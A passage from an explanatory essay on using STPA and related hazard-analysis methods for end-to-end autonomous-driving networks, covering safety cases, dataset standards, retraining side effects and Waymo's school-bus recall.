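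Treating the network as a single controller weakens claims of completeness most. Thomas claims in slides that a complete set of unsafe control actions "will fully bound the necessary safe behavior". The four types cover every way a command can be unsafe, but analysts also have to list the contexts, and no proof shows that this list is complete. In a modular stack, the fourth step helps to extend the list, because each cause that analysts find suggests new contexts. For example, an analyst who has read the reset rule knows to add "the label changes while she is crossing". With an opaque network, analysts get far fewer such hints.

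Engineers can replace some of the missing explanation with statistics. If a network passes 300 randomly chosen variations of the bicycle scene without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 percent of such variations, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But this holds only for variations like those in the test. The National Academies point out a similar limit for networks meant to recognise unfamiliar situations. Engineers have to assume that their data varies in all the ways that will matter on the road, and they can't check this before the system is in use.

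### The comparison with human drivers

STPA's defenders can reasonably reply that analysts have always applied the method to human beings, whose minds they can't inspect. In Leveson and Thomas's handbook, a pilot has the same place in the diagram as a computer. The process model becomes a mental model and the control algorithm becomes a set of procedures or habits, but the four types of unsafe control action stay the same. Thomas uses the same templates for people, so "the operator shall brake within so many seconds" becomes part of a written procedure.

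The fourth step also works for people. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that its switches did not register weight on the wheels, and its thrust reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop the aircraft. It accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment. The pilots' expectation is a satisfying explanation of their action, and finding it did not require examining their brains. It also suggests a repair, such as a clear signal in the cockpit that the reversers are still locked.

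The objection is that this explanation relies on a great deal of prior knowledge about people. Psychologists and accident investigators have catalogued human failings for decades. The National Academies mention a few, such as losing track of the situation or missing signs of danger. *UniSTPA* (2025) cites France's extension of STPA, which uses a model of human controllers to find hazardous scenarios. Where the known failings don't cover a case, an analyst can still imagine sitting in the cockpit.

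None of this helps much with a network. Researchers have found that a driving network left the road more often when all other traffic was gone, and that a model planned almost as well with blank cameras, and few analysts would have guessed either result.

People are also more alike than networks in what they find easy and hard. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then lets her drive almost anywhere. This is reasonable because someone who notices a pedestrian in a red coat will also notice one in a blue coat. Examiners can't assume this of a network, and they can't assume that two networks with similar test scores have the same weaknesses. Retraining a network may also give it new weaknesses.

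Defenders can reply that the catalogue of human failings came from experiments and accidents, and that engineers can build one for networks much faster. Engineers can run the same network through the bicycle scene a thousand times, changing one detail each time, whereas a human driver would recognise the scene by the second attempt. All cars with the same sensors and software version carry identical copies of the network, so a result from one applies to all of them until the next update. Researchers have already found some entries for the network catalogue, such as heavy reliance on the car's own speed, in more than one model.

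Running identical copies of a network in many cars is also a danger, because if one copy fails to detect a pedestrian in a certain kind of light, every other copy will fail in the same way. If only one human driver in a thousand would overlook a pedestrian in that light, drivers will still see most people who cross in it.

The comparison therefore justifies using STPA on a controller that nobody can inspect, and the first three steps work just as well without inspection. But it doesn't show that the fourth step works equally well for people and networks. Analysts can use general knowledge of people to infer much of what they can't observe in a human controller. The equivalent knowledge of driving networks is only a few years old, comes mostly from small research models, and may no longer hold after the next round of training.

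### Designing controls around the network

Analysts can limit the damage from late braking even if they can't explain why the network brakes late. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, modify STPA for this purpose. They treat a learned model as an unreliable component and move directly from listing hazards to designing safeguards around it. A safeguard can prevent a hazard, reduce how often it occurs, make it less likely to cause a loss, or make the loss less severe.

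In the bicycle example, engineers could use all four:

- keep the car off unlit roads with several lanes
- on other roads at night, limit it to 50 km/h, which raises the permitted delay from 1.5 to 3.8 seconds
- add a separate emergency braking system
- make that system brake hard even when it can no longer avoid a collision

Engineers can use any of these safeguards without knowing why the network was late. But they have to analyse each one, because it is a new controller with its own unsafe control actions. A separate braking system, for example, brings back the conflicts between planner and checker that any validation layer has to resolve.

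Hong and colleagues' example is an app that recommends hiking trails, so it offers little evidence about controls that must act within a second. It does show how quickly such an analysis grows. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They then designed safeguards for three of those. They warn that the analysis soon becomes unmanageable and that developers may rely too heavily on the language model. Even a list of 1,159 hazards may be incomplete.

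The last two steps were useful even for this app. The first design included a dashboard for monitoring the model. When Hong and colleagues looked for ways the monitoring could fail, they noticed that nothing ensured an operator would check the dashboard regularly, or keep checking after too many false alerts. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false ones, and a person to follow up with the operator every month. Uber's supervision of its operators had a similar gap in 2018.

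*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) had already applied STPA to a neural-network controller with a run-time safeguard. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) had adapted the method to cover how developers build machine-learning systems as well as how those systems operate.

The National Academies also conclude that engineers have to design systems around imperfect learned components. They contrast an image classifier that is right 97 percent of the time with a common requirement that safety-critical systems make no more than one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, since a car sees a pedestrian in many images and one wrong label needn't cause a crash, but it shows how much the rest of the system has to contribute. To get from a 3 percent error rate to one in a billion by redundancy alone, engineers would need six classifiers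 with independent errors (0.03⁶ is about 0.7 in a billion), and real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult images.

For this reason the National Academies also recommend changing how the system behaves when it is uncertain. For example, if a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and get a better view. Engineers can turn this into another constraint for the bicycle scene and test it from outside: whenever her appearance makes her hard to identify, the car must slow down within a set time. A car that slows from 72 to 50 km/h while its network still hasn't identified her needs only about half the distance to stop.

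### Safety cases for a model that follows instructions

Engineers who have tested a network from outside still need to argue that the results justify putting it on the road. They often do this in a safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAISE, a method for building safety cases for vision-language-action models. The paper applies RAISE to SimLingo, a driving model that uses a camera, follows written instructions and generates explanations of its actions.

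RAISE is based on hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a standard method in the car industry, rather than STPA. Analysts list what the system should do, consider how each function could go wrong in various situations, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. Yu and colleagues list five functions for SimLingo, including processing camera information properly and rejecting dangerous instructions. They don't describe how the network carries out these functions, so their analysis also treats SimLingo as a single unit.

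The researchers also add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the model follows a harmless instruction. They use the hazardous and safe events to derive two reusable patterns of argument, one for showing that a model rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts safe ones. A model that refused every instruction would satisfy only the first pattern, just as a car that brakes for everyone would fail the second row of the braking table.

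In STPA, a passenger's instruction is an input from another controller. The two patterns concern whether the model should follow it, which corresponds to giving or not giving a command. Timing and duration need separate arguments, because a car that accepts a safe instruction to stop may still hit someone if it obeys three seconds late.

The choice of situations is also narrower than in the bicycle example. Yu and colleagues consider nine, including changing lanes, overtaking, reversing and driving at constant speed. All nine describe what the car is doing without specifying what a pedestrian is doing. The simulator's pedestrians behave randomly, so one might cross with a bicycle outside a crosswalk, but the list doesn't ensure that this case is tested. An STPA analyst would have to include that pedestrian in the context of an unsafe control action.

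Yu and colleagues limit their safety argument for SimLingo to the CARLA simulator, and they plan to cover ambiguous instructions and conflicting sensor information later. Their patterns organise the evidence but can't make up for missing tests. If SimLingo obeyed an instruction to accelerate towards a woman with a bicycle, the safety case would show which claim had failed, but engineers would still have to find out why.

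## Hazard analysis extended into the network and its training

An analyst who treats a driving network as a single controller can specify when it must brake, but can't explain why it brakes late. Researchers have extended STPA to try to explain part of this. Some divide the network into smaller controllers and analyse what passes between them. Others analyse the people who train the network, since people can usually say what they decided and why.

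### DeepSTPA: a control loop for each layer

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. Only two modelled development as well as operation, and none modelled the inside of a component. It proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, to fill both gaps. An analyst draws the usual control loop for the working system, then adds loops for the stages of development and for the layers of the network.

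The DeepSTPA case study is an automatic emergency braking system built on a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA already identifies the unsafe control action "the braking component does not provide the correct signal". DeepSTPA adds two possible faults inside the network. A convolutional layer, which slides a small window over its input to extract features, may move the window in steps so large that it misses detail. The output layer may overrate a bad action because the estimated reward differs from the true one.

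Convolutional layers can lose a distant person when they shrink the image. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person half a metre wide and 80 metres away is about 6 pixels wide (1,000 × 0.5 ÷ 80). If the layers shrink every 32 pixels of width to one cell, the person takes up about a fifth of a cell's width. Engineers can spot this risk from the design before training. But each cell holds many numbers, and only tests on the trained network can show whether some of them represent the person.

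The functions that DeepSTPA assigns to layers describe their arithmetic, such as extracting features, reducing the amount of data or selecting an action. They would be the same in a network that sorted photographs. DeepSTPA gives no layer a driving task, such as recording which way a pedestrian is walking, so this kind of diagram cannot show a fault like Uber's track reset.

Qi and colleagues list an incomplete reward function and wrong training settings as unsafe control actions during development. They trace wrong reward estimates to causes such as poor generalisation and rewards that come too rarely, and recommend remedies such as more varied data. Most of this would be familiar to anyone who trains such networks.

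The researchers compared their analysis with an earlier STPA of an emergency braking system. They rated ordinary STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively" but taking more time and being more difficult. They reason that a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones. This does make the list longer, but they didn't test whether the extra entries help engineers find a real fault in a trained network.

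### UniSTPA: a box for each module

*UniSTPA* (2025) divides the model by driving task. Its case study is a system that drives on highways and hands control to a human when it reaches its limits. Its diagram shows perception, navigation, and prediction and planning as separate parts of one end-to-end model, and follows the model through five stages of development and use. The researchers list 14 unsafe control actions, which they call representative because they lacked space for a full list.

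| Stage | Unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | Leaving out scenes of vehicles weaving at ramps |
| Data preparation | 3 | Failing to resolve conflicting sensor data at high speed |
| Training | 4 | Inaccurate prediction of other cars' lane changes |
| Verification | 2 | Missing a conflict between trajectories in dense traffic |
| Deployment | 3 | Failing to ask the driver to take over |

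Only three of the 14 belong to the stage when the car is on the road. The researchers argue that ordinary STPA would have missed most of the others, which is plausible for an analysis that covers only driving. But they did not have a second team carry out an ordinary STPA of the same system, or check whether a trained model had the flaws they listed. Part of the difference also comes from the choice of system boundary, since ordinary STPA allows analysts to include development.

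*UniSTPA* gives four causes for the inaccurate lane-change predictions: too little data on complex lane changes, an overly simple model, delays in passing information between modules, and loss weights that give lane changes too little importance. Only the delay is an interface hazard, and engineers can measure it without knowing what the message means. The published entries include no case in which perception sends the right information on time but planning misreads it, a fault that is harder to find inside a trained network.

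### When a drawn boundary can be trusted

In a diagram of a modular stack, the arrow from prediction to planning shows the only route by which forecasts reach the planner, but UniAD's planner also reads the overhead grid directly. Joint training doesn't guarantee that a module performs the function it is named for, or that the planner uses its output. VAD planned almost as well with blank cameras, so a diagram that showed its planner depending heavily on perception would be misleading.

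*UniSTPA* covers only modular end-to-end models. A monolithic model has no separate modules for an analyst to draw between the cameras and the steering. The analyst could add a box for prediction, but would have to guess where to put it.

Probes and interventions could test such a guess. Before analysts relied on a boundary between prediction and planning, they would need evidence that:

- a probe can read other road users' future movements there better than it can from the raw inputs
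- changing that information changes the plan in the right direction and by the right amount, and more than a random change of the same size does
- the planner doesn't receive the same information by another route
- these results hold in rare and dangerous scenes, and again after every retraining

Jeon and colleagues' experiments on small driving networks provide some evidence on the first two points. Testing for another route requires a further experiment. Suppose a car brakes at 4 m/s² when a pedestrian steps out. Engineers replay the scene but hold the numbers at the supposed boundary at their empty-road values. If the braking falls to zero, it depends on the boundary. If the car still brakes at 3 m/s², another route can produce most of the braking, and an analysis of the boundary would miss many of the possible causes of late braking.

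Analysts can also divide the task by time, which requires no claim about how the network works internally. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL-STPA* for a simulated delivery drone controlled by one network. They divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, then tested obstacle avoidance separately. The drone got past a single tree in all 20 flights in still air, but in only 55 percent of flights in a wind of 9 metres per second.

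The researchers judged the drone safe to use in conditions close to its training, including winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, where it succeeded 95 percent of the time. This judgment is generous, because if the figure also comes from 20 flights, it is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 20 percent. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than their limit of 0.25 metres, which is the first hazard on their list. Dividing the mission showed where the network was weak, but Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they still have a limited understanding of what causes its decisions.

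### Training decisions as control actions

Development can also be drawn as a control loop. The developers are the controller, the network in training is the controlled process, and the feedback consists of test results and reports from the road. For the woman pushing a bicycle, an analyst might write entries like these:

| Decision | How it could be unsafe | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | The data team leaves out people who cross away from crosswalks | Include a minimum number of such scenes |
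| Labelling | Annotators call her a pedestrian in one frame and a cyclist in the next | Keep one label per person throughout a recording |
| Setting loss weights | Developers reward smoothness so much that late, gentle braking scores best | Early braking must score better in every bicycle scene |
| Releasing | Managers approve an update because its average score rose, although it brakes later for her | No release while the network exceeds a braking limit |

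Analysts can explain managers' actions much better than the network's. If managers approve a dangerous update, their process model was wrong, perhaps because the test report gave only an average, which can be fixed by changing the report.

One of the entries in *UniSTPA* is training that puts too much emphasis on efficient high-speed cruising, at the expense of safety where ramps merge. The paper links this to three hazards but doesn't trace its causes, so an invented example may help. Suppose a network learns by reinforcement learning and loses one point for every second of travel time. Near a ramp, it can hold 120 km/h or slow to 100 km/h for 500 metres, which costs 3 seconds. Slowing reduces the chance of a dangerously small gap from 10 in 10,000 ramps to 1 in 10,000. Training favours slowing only if

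penalty for a dangerous gap × 0.0009 > 3 points

The penalty therefore has to exceed about 3,300 points, or 55 minutes of travel time. Developers might set it at 1,800 points, thinking half an hour is severe, but the network would learn not to slow down. If merging cars also appeared only a third as often in the simulator as on real roads, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 points. In STPA's terms, setting a penalty of 1,800 points is unsafe in this context, and the likely cause is that nobody worked out how the penalty compares with the time saved.

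A similar trade-off appears in published results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, retrained an end-to-end model on cases it handled poorly. On Bench2Drive, its average over five driving skills rose from 64.4 to 67.8 percent, but its success at merging fell from 58.8 to 53.3 percent. They give no margin of error for individual skills, so the fall may be partly chance. Still, a manager who saw only the average would have no reason to check merging.

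Rismani and colleagues apply STPA to development in more detail, though in three cases outside driving: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and a storyboard image generator. In the sepsis case, one unsafe control action is the data team choosing clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on them could score well by repeating what doctors already suspect, which is no use as an early warning. This resembles a driving network that learns to brake for crosswalk stripes rather than for pedestrians.

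Their entries identify who acts, such as the data team or the model developers, so someone is responsible for each repair. They also found missing feedback between the people who collect a dataset and those who later train a model on it. Most entries in *UniSTPA* don't identify who acts. For example, "Insufficient detection of small obstacles" describes a flaw in the trained network, and an analyst still has to find the decision that caused it.

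However, Rismani and colleagues point out that developers choose a model's structure and data but don't control, and sometimes don't understand, what it learns. They treat this as a limit on drawing a system boundary around the model. Their evaluation consists mainly of their own reflections on the three cases, checks by subject experts and a pilot with four graduate students, so it can't show how many harms the method prevents.

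### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a published specification for safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses the risk that errors or shortcomings in an AI system's output make the vehicle behave unsafely. According to ISO's advance summary, it covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures to contain failures, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument.

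Under the specification, developers treat a dataset much like a safety-related part. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the specification's dataset lifecycle, which runs from requirements and design through safety analysis and testing to maintenance. Developers look for gaps in the data that could affect safety and propose countermeasures. They also have to monitor the system in use and manage changes to it. In the case of the woman with the bicycle, this could mean a written requirement that the dataset include scenes of people crossing in the middle of a block, and evidence that it does.

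Applying this to a whole driving network is harder. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's acceptable risk has already been broken down into measurable targets for the AI component, which is not the case for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. A detector can have a target such as a maximum share of missed pedestrians. An end-to-end network does nearly all of the driving, so its target is close to "drive safely", and developers have to divide that into testable requirements. The STPA table of unsafe braking actions is one way to begin.

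Published examples mostly cover the easier case, perception. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) uses an object detector as its worked example, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) also uses perception as its main example.

### Repair by rule and repair by retraining

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object was reclassified. An engineer could search the code for every part that read those positions and test each one. Developers who retrain a network can't trace the effects this way, because retraining adjusts weights that the network also uses in other situations.

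Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, measured how retraining changes two planning networks, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They updated each network on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes in sequence, then ran the original and updated versions through the same 56 simulated 20-second drives. A network passed a drive if it caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made enough progress.

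| Planner and method of updating | Passed originally | Passes lost | Passes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all parameters | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, small added layers with rehearsal | 32 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner, all parameters | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added layers | 48 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added layers with rehearsal | 48 | 1 | 2 |

Rehearsal, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into each update, prevented most of the damage to Diffusion Planner but not to PlanTF. Nearly all the damage to Diffusion Planner's added layers came from one group of scenes, "stationary". When the researchers trained on that group earlier in the sequence, the next update largely undid the harm. A company that released the version between those two updates would have deployed much worse driving software.

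Much of the change was not visible in average pass rates. A single PlanTF update reversed the result, from pass to fail or from fail to pass, in 26 to 29 percent of drives outside the group it was meant to improve, yet the overall pass rate fell by at most 6 percentage points. Across 12 series of updates, Li and colleagues compared the results on each earlier group just after training on it with the results at the end of the series, and counted 116 lost passes and 117 gained ones. Some of this is randomness in training, since two networks trained the same way from different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 drives, but a new failure is just as dangerous to a pedestrian if it arose by chance.

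Approving an update because it passes the release test can be an unsafe control action. The researchers approved updates to PlanTF if they brought its planned paths closer to the recorded ones. They approved 6 of the 12 final versions by this test, and all six drove worse than the original in simulation.

These planners receive lists of objects instead of camera images, and the researchers trained the original PlanTF themselves. Updating on one group at a time is also harsher than retraining on everything together. When the researchers mixed all the groups, much of the loss disappeared, but the networks still didn't beat the originals' driving scores. The results therefore show that retraining can do harm elsewhere, but not how often it does in commercial cars.

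End-to-end models have the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that continuing to train one by plain reinforcement learning lowered its NAVSIM score by 3.1 to 7.3 points. In *MindDrive* (2025), training a vision-language-action model beyond its best point lowered its driving score from 78.0 to 73.7 and its success rate from 55 to 45 percent, which the paper attributes to forgetting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports severe forgetting in vision-language models after developers retrained all of the models' parameters on driving data. Training only small additions to the models preserved more knowledge, but most still didn't improve in rare situations.

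Liu and colleagues keep their repair more local by leaving the original network unchanged. They train small additions on the hard cases, and the car uses them only in scenes that resemble those cases. The developers set the threshold for switching. The model scored 91.6 on NAVSIM with the best setting and 90.3 with a stricter one. The method protects most of the old behaviour by adding a hand-written interface, so engineers have to ask what happens when the car turns the additions on or off at the wrong time.

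### Waymo's school-bus recall

The best public record of a disputed repair concerns Waymo. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo identified a software problem that contributed to its cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. In STPA's terms, the cars stopped braking too soon.

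Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering the software in 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB's investigation of the Austin incidents. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest just days earlier.

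Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update and had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, reports that Waymo also said it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. But on 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them.

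None of these accounts attributes the fault to Waymo's software architecture, or explains whether Waymo changed a rule, retrained a model or did both. Collecting data on light patterns would help with either repair. The accounts also don't give the number of buses that Waymo's cars met before and after the update, so the incident counts can't show whether the failure rate fell.

The case still shows how feedback can contradict a process model. Waymo believed that the update had worked, but reports from a school district contradicted this. The tests before release had apparently covered too few of the ways a stopped bus can look or behave. To catch this failure, a test would have to run for the whole stop and vary the bus's lights while the car waits, much as the test with the bicycle varies the woman's appearance while she crosses.

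### How far training can control a hazard nobody can locate

Developers can reduce a hazard through training without finding its cause inside the network. They need to describe the hazard as something the car does, collect or simulate scenes in which it occurs, and measure whether it becomes rarer. Examples include driving on while a bus's red lights are flashing and braking late for a person whose appearance changes. If a network had learned something like a track reset, training it on enough scenes in which a person's appearance changes might remove the fault, even if nobody knew it was there.

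Side effects are harder to control, but developers can find them by comparing versions scene by scene. Suppose an update fixes 200 of 100,000 test scenes but fails 100 others that the previous version passed. The average pass rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, so the update meets a release rule based on the average. If the rule also counts lost passes, engineers have 100 scenes to examine first. Li and colleagues recommend counting lost passes against the version already in use, and checking how many results would change anyway because of randomness in training.

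This comparison can't find failures in scenes that the test set lacks. Extending STPA to development makes such gaps less likely, because analysts must ask who chose the scenes and what they left out. But the analysts still have to think of the missing scenes.

Test results also apply to only one version of a network, so developers have to repeat the tests after every update, even for hazards they believe they have fixed.
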